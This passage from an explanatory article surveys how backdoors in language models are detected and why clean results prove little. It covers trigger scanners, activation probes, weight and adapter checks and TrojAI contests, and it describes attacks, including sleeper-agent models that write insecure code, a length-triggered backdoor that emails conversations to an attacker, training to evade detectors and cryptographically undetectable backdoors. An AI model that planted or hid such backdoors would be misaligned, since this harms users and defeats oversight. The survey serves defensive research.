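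The scanner can often succeed by recovering only part of the trigger. In one Llama model, it found a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar but still produced the payload every time. The scanner missed five fixed-phrase backdoors. In three of them, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, which the model had also leaked, above the trigger. In the other two, and in the insecure-code model that the scanner also missed, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

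Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two query-only scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. ICLScan detected 33% and 42%, even with the exact payload in its prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing rivals to their own scanner, but the rates are well below what the earlier tests of BAIT and ICLScan suggested.

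The test conditions favored a scanner that searches the model's memory for triggers. In the fixed-phrase experiments, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger, right after the marker that the scanner uses as its prompt. A model might not leak a trigger this way if an outsider had scattered it through web pages that the model trained on before learning any chat format. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that a trigger may depend on context instead of a fixed string, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss secret phrases that developers plant to identify their models, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that also handle images.

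The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It depends more on the payload, because its final step measures either repeated answers or vulnerable code. In the running example, it might well extract "Marlowe Freight" from the coding assistant, but the defender would still need a test that detects a missing login check.

Weight edits pose a more basic problem for the leak test, because they may involve no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a smaller version of the test on one model with a poisoned adapter and one with edited weights. The first produced its fixed payload phrase in 31 of 39 continuations, although the trigger never appeared. The second leaked neither its trigger nor its payload.

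### Signals in the model's internal activity

A backdoored model has to respond differently when the trigger is present, and a defender may be able to see the difference before the model writes anything. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

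Their probe needed only one question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". The researchers ran both versions through the model and recorded the list of numbers that a middle layer produced at the last token. Subtracting one list from the other gave a direction, *v*. They then scored each new request *x* by how far its own list, *h(x)*, pointed in that direction:

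*v* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no)

score(*x*) = *h(x)* · *v*

A probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" separated requests that would produce insecure code from other requests with an AUC of 0.993, even though the question contained neither the trigger nor an example of the payload. Similar probes also worked on models with different sizes, triggers and payloads. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the method found no difference between requests that gave the year as 2023 and those that gave it as 2024.

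The probe detected more than the date. In the middle layers, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 had a large effect on the internal activity for coding questions, where the model would then sabotage its answers, but little effect for general questions, which it would answer normally. The activity therefore seemed to reflect what the model was about to do.

The difference was so large that it may have been easy to find. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions had an AUC of 0.953, though most did poorly and a defender would have needed triggered examples to know which to use. Questions unrelated to danger, with one clearly false answer, gave AUCs of up to 0.987. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that their method of planting the backdoors may have made the signal this strong. Later researchers who used probes to look for deception were similarly concerned that these models were too simple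 a test.

Anthropic was mainly interested in models that might become deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor, and the experiment provides little evidence about them. The objection matters less for planted backdoors, since a real attacker might fine-tune a model in much the same way, but an attacker could also use a very different method. A fairer test would use backdoors planted in several ways by people who did not build the probe.

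A probe of this kind is also better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking a file before deployment, because the model's internal activity stays normal until a request contains the trigger. A software firm running the coding assistant could score every request and notice that those naming Marlowe Freight stood out, but during testing it would notice this only if someone happened to type the name.

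### Weights that look out of place

A detector that examines only the weights doesn't need the trigger. Zeng and colleagues built one for their own attack, Lazarus, which overwrites a few dormant neurons so that each writes one token of the payload. Forcing a token this way leaves unusual values in the neuron's three weight vectors, *g*, *u* and *d*.

The detector examines five properties of the neurons in the last gated layer. Two came from studying how AI models identified edited checkpoints. For one, the detector adds the logarithms of the lengths of *g*, *u* and *d* and looks for a neuron whose total is extreme for its layer. For the other, it ranks the neurons by each length separately and looks for one near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

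The other three follow from the design of the attack, and the detector checks them on the neuron with the longest *d*. It checks whether *g* and *u* point in the same direction, because the version of Lazarus calculated without training makes them equal. It also checks whether *d* points towards one particular output token, and whether it is long enough to make the model output that token.

Zeng and colleagues had 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the detector on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. The detector had no reference model.

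| Properties used | Edited checkpoints found, of 35 | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The two from AI models' inspections | 32 (91.4%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| The three from the attack's design | 28 (80.0%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 (91.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |

The result probably overstates how well the detector would work on a model from an unknown source. All the edited checkpoints were versions of the same three models, so the detector was trained on models closely related to the ones in the test. Every edit also used Lazarus. The detector reads only the last gated layer, so it could miss a backdoor in another layer. Tanveer's edit of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, changed weights only where tokens enter the model and where it selects the next one, so this detector would not have read the parts that changed.

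The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect all 217 checkpoints. Each inspection lasted up to two hours, and the AI model could read the weights and run the checkpoint, but had no reference model and no hint about the attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the 114 checkpoints that had been edited to contain a backdoor, wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean ones, and reached no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reached verdicts more often. It correctly cleared 96 clean checkpoints and wrongly flagged two, but it also cleared 47 of the backdoored ones, about four in ten.

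Adapters are easier to search because they contain only the changes to a larger model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) examines an adapter's changes to the model's attention calculations using spectral statistics, which describe how a change is spread across independent directions. For example, if a change has strengths of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions, the first accounts for 64/66, or 97%, of the sum of the squared strengths, compared with a third if all three were equal.

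The researchers calibrated the detector separately for three base models with about 2 or 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each. The detector then cleanly separated harmless from poisoned adapters in a held-out test. It does this without running the model, so a hub could use it to check every uploaded adapter.

The need to calibrate for each base model may limit this approach. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a detector that examined weights also depended on the base model used to calibrate it, whereas one that tested behaviour worked on other models without adjustment. The study traced its backdoors mainly to the gated feed-forward part of the middle and later layers, not to attention. If an adapter changed only the feed-forward part, a detector that examines attention weights would find no changes.

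Security companies have also begun to build such tools. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

### Comparing a model with a clean copy

A reference model gives the defender a more direct clue, because any difference between its weights and the suspect model's shows where someone changed something. This comparison can reveal edits that test prompts do not. Tanveer's edit of Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, and the edited and original models gave the same token the highest probability at every point in eight test prompts.

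Tanveer detected the edit in the weights by measuring how far each row had moved from the original and comparing that change with those of the other rows. The detector flags a row if its change is more than three standard deviations above the average. The largest change in the edited model was 226 standard deviations above the average.

Legitimate fine-tuning makes such differences harder to interpret. Tanveer compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with three altered versions: one with a direct weight edit, one with a backdoor learned from poisoned data, and one with harmless fine-tuning.

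| Version | Largest row change, in standard deviations above average | Weight matrices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight edit | 20.4 | 3 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 14.6 | 196 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | 196 |

The detector flagged all three. The direct edit still stands out because it changed so few matrices. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared base because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an edit like theirs changes a few neurons a great deal. But the poisoned and harmless fine-tunes look almost the same. For the bank that distrusts its fine-tuner, comparison with the base model could expose a crude edit but might not reveal a backdoor that the fine-tuner had trained in.

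Tanveer built a scanner called Neural Sentinel that combines several signals and can work without a reference model. It tries rare and special tokens from the model's vocabulary as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and puts the candidates into ordinary chat prompts. A program then searches the answers for requests to run software, download files or take similar actions, without carrying them out. In one backdoored model, the scanner found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator.

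The scanner labels each file as backdoored, suspicious or clean. It labelled four of the five backdoored files as backdoored. It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean files, as suspicious. The scanner therefore found 80% of the backdoors with no false alarms if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but it flagged all 22 files if "suspicious" counts too.

Neural Sentinel flagged clean models partly because rare and special tokens produce unusual activity in them too. Its strongest verdict is more useful because it depends on the model generating a request for a suspicious action, but Tanveer had refined the rules for that verdict on the same files. The tool would also be unlikely to find the Marlowe Freight backdoor, because the name is made of ordinary words and a program without a login check contains no suspicious commands.

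### TrojAI and the detection contests

Most of these results come from researchers who tested their own detectors, often on backdoors they had also built. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, addressed this in its TrojAI programme. Research teams built detectors using sample models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists test and evaluation teams from NIST, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

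In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in 2023, the organisers planted many backdoors in language models, told entrants the payloads and asked them to find the triggers. Knowing the payloads gave entrants a large advantage over most defenders. In a 2024 analysis of the results, Maloyan and colleagues reported that entrants could find strings that produced a payload much more easily than they could recover the planted triggers. The best entries had a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering all the planted triggers. Sentences chosen at random from text resembling the sample triggers did about as well.

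The contest showed that a language model can have many working triggers that nobody planted. These accidental triggers help a defender who only wants to know whether some input produces a known payload, but they make trigger inversion less reliable as evidence of tampering, since a search may also find one in a clean model. Inversion methods have improved since 2023, and the leaked text that Bullwinkel and colleagues use gives the search a much better starting point. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues also sometimes found working triggers that looked nothing like the planted ones.

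| Clue | Access needed | Best result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very small patch works for one label | Weights and clean images | Can expose backdoors in classifiers with few labels | Large triggers, triggers for only some kinds of image, free text |
| Memorised poison | Model files and the means to run them | 36 of 41 fixed-phrase and 5 of 6 insecure-code models found; 0 of 13 clean models flagged on the fixed-phrase test | Weight edits, triggers that depend on context, payloads the final step doesn't measure |
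| Internal activity before an answer | Activity during use | AUC of 0.993 on *Sleeper Agents* models | Nothing to detect until the trigger appears; the signal may depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor |
| Unusual neurons | Weights | 32 of 35 Lazarus edits found; 3 of 31 clean models flagged | Other kinds of edit, and edits in other layers |
| Unusual adapter weights | Adapter file, plus sample adapters for the same base model | Clean separation on three base models | Base models without calibration, parts of the adapter the detector doesn't read |
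| Difference from a reference model | Both sets of weights | An edit to 0.0002% of parameters stood out by 226 standard deviations | Poisoned fine-tuning that looks like harmless fine-tuning |
| Rare tokens that lead to suspicious actions | Model files and the means to run them | 4 of 5 backdoored files labelled backdoored; all 17 clean files labelled suspicious | Triggers made of ordinary words, payloads that don't request an action |

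## Why does a clean test result not show that a model has no backdoor?

A clean result is evidence only about the triggers, inputs and attacks that the test covered, and no test covers them all. There are too many possible triggers to try, random tests reveal little about inputs that an attacker picks, and most published detectors have been tested against weaker attackers than a user might face. If backdoors are rare, most alarms will be false, which tempts users to make their detectors less sensitive. More generally, according to a 2024 theorem, no detector can work against every attacker unless the set of possible inputs is very small.

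### Trying every trigger

Suppose a tester suspects that the trigger is a string of three tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ such strings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years. A fourth token would raise that to 3.2 million years. *CSO-LLM* (Li, 2026) allows for vocabularies of up to 150,000 tokens, and at that size trying every three-token string would take 107 years.

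Each string also needs several tests, because a backdoor may respond only to certain requests or only when the trigger is in a certain place. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller search on backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the weights and knew what misbehaviour to look for. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 single tokens into some 150 prompts, making 3.6 million queries per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A real search would probably do worse, because the researchers made sure that the trigger was among the candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had been in training.

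A high score did not always indicate a backdoor, either. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens made it label unsafe prompts as safe. In another case, so many other tokens worked that the planted trigger ranked 345th.

Testers cannot list every possible trigger for some backdoors. People can raise a topic in endless different words, and *You Are the Trigger* studies backdoors that respond to who is speaking. Hughes and colleagues planted one backdoor that made models write negatively about a particular celebrity whenever he came up. A tester who did not already suspect that person would have little reason to ask about him. Triggers that combine several conditions are also hard to find, even if each condition has a manageable number of options. For example, if a backdoor requires a specific token, topic and date, then 100,000 tokens, 1,000 topics and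 365 dates give 36.5 billion possible combinations.

Backdoors with broad triggers also tend to respond to related subjects, so a tester could find such a backdoor by trying one. For example, a model that had learned to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. Even so, Reese and colleagues concluded from the TrojAI programme that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on concepts or conversational context.

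### A trigger that is not in the words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) described a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. Because the order of tokens matters, a language model processes their positions as well as their identities. Training can link that positional information to a payload, so the text that triggers the backdoor can be completely ordinary.

The researchers first trained four small language models to sort news articles, but to give the attacker's label when an article was a chosen length, within a range of lengths or above a threshold length. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time in every case and had little effect on accuracy at other lengths. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, it succeeded 91.4% of the time on average.

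To find out what triggered the backdoor, they altered the position numbers attached to short articles without changing the words. When they added the same amount to every position, the model still gave the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, the label's natural frequency. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this rate to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. The backdoor was therefore triggered by the distances between tokens.

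In a more harmful version, the model learned to email the conversation to an attacker once the conversation was long enough. It did so correctly in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens, 37% of those with 500 to 700, and 75% of longer ones. Nobody has to send a special trigger, because an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor as it grows. A tester who sent thousands of short questions, each in a new conversation, would probably see nothing wrong.

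Three established defences mostly failed against length triggers. ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, still left the attack working 90.5% of the time at its most aggressive setting. It helped only because deleting words shortened the text. BAIT, which looks for the payload, found nothing. STRIP, which mixes other text into the input, worked only when the added text pushed the input over the length threshold.

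Wen and colleagues stress that their backdoor can be detected. A defender who thinks of length can send similar requests at many lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. The activation boundary is blurred, so the defender doesn't have to hit the exact length. But that test would not help against a trigger based on another property nobody has thought of. An attacker can also require both a certain length and a certain word, as the researchers did in a further experiment.

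### What random tests can show

Testers who cannot try everything usually take a sample. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

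*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If a model passes a test of this size without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.1% of such requests. If the failure rate were higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound after *n* tests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

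The bound applies only to requests chosen in the same way as the test requests, and an attacker does not choose requests at random. Suppose that ten in a million requests name Marlowe Freight, as before, but that the attacker has improved the backdoor so that it never activates on other requests. The chance that 3,000 random requests include the name at least once is about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the tester finds nothing and correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1%, even though the model still leaves out the login check in nearly every program it writes for Marlowe Freight.

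The tester would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of including the name, and would then have to notice the missing check. If the trigger were a secret string that only the attacker sends, ordinary requests would never reveal it, however many the tester sent. Leakage gives the tester a better chance. The original Marlowe backdoor misfired on 0.2% of requests without the trigger, so 3,000 tests would produce about six faulty programs, although the tester might dismiss them as ordinary mistakes.

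Sampling text from the model itself, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did to find memorised triggers, can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this method on a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to Harry Potter, a question about the title of the fourth book. It would not have triggered the backdoor because it did not sound obsessive.

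### When backdoors are rare

How far to trust a detector's verdict depends on both its error rates and how common backdoors are. The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for their own weight edits found 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Suppose a model hub uses it to scan 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 contains such an edit. This proportion is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

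| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 × 0.914 ≈ 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 99,900 × 0.097 ≈ 9,690 | 90,210 | 99,900 |
| Total | 9,781 | 90,219 | 100,000 |

Of the 9,781 flagged models, only 91 are backdoored, or about one in 107. An operator who has to investigate about 107 alarms for every backdoor may well raise the threshold for an alarm, and the detector will then miss more backdoored models. At the original threshold, a clean result lowers the chance that a model contains this kind of edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

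Such a detector is still useful for deciding where to look first. The hub could examine 9,781 models closely instead of 100,000 and still catch most of the backdoors. A second detector would narrow the search further. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of how fine-tuning had changed other models' weights. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). A second check with these rates would leave about 77 backdoored models and 212 clean ones if the two detectors erred independently.

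The detector's alarms are also more informative when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in ten models from a dubious account were backdoored, about half the alarms would be genuine. A firm choosing between several similar models can also avoid the flagged ones, since a false alarm then does very little harm.

Filters that check each request have the same problem on a larger scale. A detector in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. If ten in a million requests contained the trigger, it would catch about nine and raise about 99,300 false alarms. The same study traced each alarm to a particular word, which reduces the work of checking it, and identified the word containing the trigger in 94% of triggered examples.

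These calculations also assume that the published error rates hold elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues' 9.7% comes from three errors on 31 clean checkpoints, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Error rates can also vary with the models tested. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers, on two groups of public image classifiers that were almost certainly clean. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of one group and 13.7% of the other, far more than in its developers' own tests.

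Even a change in training settings can cause a detector to make errors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) found that its detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

Some alarms are hard to classify. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker might be able to exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it.

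### How researchers test defences

A detector's published success rate also depends on the attacks its developers chose. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. In 73% of cases, researchers tested their defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny images of handwritten digits and common objects. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

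The test attacks were often old and simple. The two most popular, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. Most attacks put a fixed, visible pattern on some training images and changed those images' labels. Few attacks kept the correct labels. Most papers also did not discuss what the defence did to a clean model, so a user could not work out how many of its alarms would be false.

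The review found that 58% of defences considered adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design around it. The share was 67% among defences from security conferences. Both figures are higher than the review's introduction suggests, since it says that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. Even so, about two in five defences have no evidence on the attacker most likely to beat them, and considering that attacker doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

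Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks on four network designs and three datasets. Several defences did well on MNIST. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift held attack success to 1% or less while keeping the network's accuracy at roughly 66% to 80%. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the network's accuracy or failed to finish. A low attack success rate can be misleading on its own. For example, the defence AIBD kept it below 1% at low levels of poisoning on CIFAR-100, but accuracy on clean images was under 4%.

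In tests, three methods for detecting backdoored models, including Neural Cleanse, caught successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, a newer attack that keeps the correct labels. The tests covered only images. They also used each defence's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they would after careful tuning, but a user who has never seen the attack would not know how to tune them.

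An attacker may be able to evade detection without a new method, by poisoning less of the training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that when the poisoned share fell from 5% to 0.1%, one detector's accuracy against BadNets fell from 95% to 54% and another's fell from 100% to 72%.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Better evaluation would expose weak detectors, but no detector can work against every attacker. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* by treating detection as a statistical test.

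Imagine that a fair coin decides how someone trains a model. On heads, all *N* training examples come from a clean distribution, *P*₀. On tails, a fraction *γ* of them come on average from an attacker's distribution, *P*_b. The detector receives the trained weights and some extra clean examples, and has to work out how the coin landed. Its risk is the chance of a wrong answer:

risk = ½ × Pr[it flags a clean model] + ½ × Pr[it clears a backdoored model]

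Guessing gives a risk of ½. A universal detector must keep its risk at or below some limit *α*, smaller than ½, for every *P*₀ and *P*_b that differ by at least 1 − *β* in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. If *β* is 0.001, the distribution of the attacker's examples barely overlaps that of the clean ones.

The result depends on the size of the alphabet, |*X*|, which here means the number of possible training examples. If the alphabet is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below ½. For any given detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This remains true if the detector can read all the training data and knows *P*₀ exactly, so it must also be true for a detector with only the weights. If the alphabet is finite, a risk of *α* is possible only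 if

*N* ≥ ½ log 2*α* + √( ¼ (log 2*α*)² + (*β*|*X*| − 1) log(1/2*α*) )

For a large alphabet, the right-hand side is close to √(*β*|*X*| log(1/2*α*)). To see where the square root comes from, suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from all the possibilities, while the attacker's are drawn uniformly from a secret thousandth of them. Any one of the attacker's examples could equally well be clean, so the detector can only check whether examples repeat too often. Repeats stay rare until the number of examples approaches the square root of the size of the secret set, for the same reason that a shared birthday is likely among only 23 people. A detector that knew the secret set could catch this attacker easily, but another attacker would choose a different set.

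With *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, the formula gives these minimums:

| Dataset | Minimum number of training examples |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | About 60 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | More than 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | More than 10⁹ |
| MNIST | More than 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | More than 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

Iris meets its minimum with 150 flowers, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, far fewer than its minimum. The minimum for language is also far too large to meet. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the minimum is more than 10²⁴⁸ of them.

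Very small alphabets are the exception. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with risk *α* exists whenever

*α* > 2|*X*| exp( −2*Nγ*²(1 − *β*)² / |*X*|² )

If there are only four possible examples and the attacker supplies 10% of the data, about 3,500 training examples are enough for a risk of 0.1. The detector can compare how often each example occurs with its frequency in clean data. But this guarantee requires access to the training data and knowledge of the clean distribution, and someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have both.

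The theorem means that each detector has some attack it cannot catch, and an attacker who knows the detector can look for that attack. It does not describe a single backdoor that defeats all detectors, which is closer to what some cryptographic constructions attempt. Pichler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a detector that examines data points along only one direction. The attacker moves the poisoned points and reverses their labels without changing the pattern along that direction. Half of the 150 points were poisoned and the resulting classifier changed, but the detector found nothing significant.

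### What real attackers have to do

The theorem covers many attacks that nobody would want to carry out. It requires the attacker's data to differ from clean data, but not to teach the model a working trigger or a useful payload. A real attacker needs both and must also keep the model good enough for people to use, and a detector can exploit these constraints. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific situations and argue that detector designers should make explicit assumptions about the data or the attack.

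*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) takes this approach for poisoned training data. Its algorithm provably finds the poisoned examples if two stated assumptions hold, and the paper checks those assumptions in each of its CIFAR-10 experiments. Each experiment took a lot of computation because it involved training 100,000 small models on random halves of the data.

Hiding a backdoor from a detector can also weaken the attack. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean copy's internal activity and outputs on ordinary inputs, so that a detector would find fewer differences. For backdoors that made models give negative answers, this worked fairly well on three of the four models, with an average success rate of about 68%. For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the average success rate fell from about 39% to 9%. The largest of the four models, with 8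 billion parameters, lost roughly half its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. The method also needed about twice as much computing power. A more skilful attacker might avoid some of these drawbacks.

Stated assumptions also help users interpret a clean result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that meaningful detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour. Taken literally, this requires the universal detector that the theorem rules out. But Microsoft's own scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned training data and on payloads that the scanner can measure. If the scan report stated those conditions, the software firm could see that nobody had tested its coding assistant for a missing login check.

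## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

Pichler and colleagues proved that every detector misses some attack, but a different detector might still catch that attack. Cryptographers have designed individual backdoors that defeat every efficient detector. Their proofs cover particular kinds of model and mostly assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Cryptographers also use "undetectable" in several senses, so a backdoor can be undetectable in one sense and obvious in another.

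### A guessing game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the idea a precise definition. They compare an honest training method with a dishonest one. The dishonest method produces a model and a secret key, which the attacker can later use to turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. The definition amounts to a game much like the coin toss in Pichler and colleagues' theorem. The coin decides between the two methods, and a tester who receives the model without the key has to say whether it has a backdoor. Cryptographers measure how much better the tester does than someone who guesses at random:

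advantage = 2 × Pr[the tester is right] − 1

A tester's advantage is 0 if they guess, 0.1 if they are right 55% of the time, and 1 if they are always right. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage stays close to 0 for every tester the definition allows.

Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the tester's access. Computational undetectability covers only efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, while statistical undetectability covers all testers, even those with unlimited computing power. In the statistical case, the tester's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models.

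Results also differ in how small the advantage has to be. Cryptographers usually want it to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the problem's size. Some of the results below show only that it approaches zero as a network gets wider, which guarantees little about a network of any given width.

The definition also depends on what counts as honest training, and two of the later results rely on an unusual choice. The definition rules out some triggers entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that ordinary inputs must almost never set off an undetectable backdoor. The Marlowe Freight backdoor therefore fails even the black-box version, because a tester who sends enough ordinary requests will eventually name that customer. In the cryptographic constructions, the trigger is an input that the attacker has adjusted with the key, and nobody would send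 one by accident.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell a service telling applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction works on any classifier and needs no training data. It relies on digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker builds the backdoor as follows:

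1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and keeps the signing key secret.
2. They treat every input as a message *m* followed by a small slot *z*, such as the least significant digits of the numbers in a loan application.
3. Beside the classifier, they add a second computation that uses the public key to check whether *z* is a valid signature of *m*. If it is, this computation overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the answer stands.
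4. To trigger the backdoor, they sign *m* and write the signature into *z*.

If a random guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being a valid signature, a tester who made a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of triggering the backdoor. Searching more cleverly does not help, because any efficient method of finding a valid signature would break the signature scheme. Reading every weight does not help either, since the model contains only the public key. Seeing earlier triggers also doesn't help anyone make new ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

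The backdoor is undetectable only to black-box testers. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking computation, so a white-box tester who recognises it can reject the model without knowing how to trigger the backdoor. But the check need not make the network conspicuously large, because for some signature schemes it fits into four layers and can run alongside the network's existing layers.

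Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer and keeping its size similar, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. The rewritten network has enough redundancy that changing any one weight leaves its output the same, so the gradient is zero for every weight. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network might become suspicious when training had no effect.

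### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To defeat white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of network that learns from random Fourier features. For an input *x*, it computes

*h(x)* = sign( Σ *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)) )

The vectors *g*ᵢ and offsets *b*ᵢ are random, and training never changes them. Training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ, which determine how much each cosine counts towards the yes-or-no answer.

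The attacker follows this method exactly, except that they tamper with the random numbers. They choose a secret vector *k* and draw each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor, they add *k* to the input. Each cosine in the formula stays the same when a whole number is added to the expression inside the inner brackets, and changes sign when a further half is added. For example, if the expression is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 3.5 makes the expression 3.6 and the cosine −0.81. The same happens to all the other cosines, so their weighted sum changes sign and the answer flips.

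The network has no extra branch or unusual layer for an inspector to find. The vectors look random in most directions and bunch into thin slabs only along the direction of *k*. Someone who knew *k* could check for the slabs immediately. Without *k*, telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is an instance of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on those lattice problems being hard. Spectral methods for finding poisoned data would also fail unless they could solve the lattice problems.

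Even if a client supplied the data and received a mathematical proof that the supplier had run the agreed algorithm on it, the model could still contain the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers used in training. Similarly, even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, a supplier with an undetectable backdoor for that method could produce a classifier that looked just as robust but could be fooled on every input.

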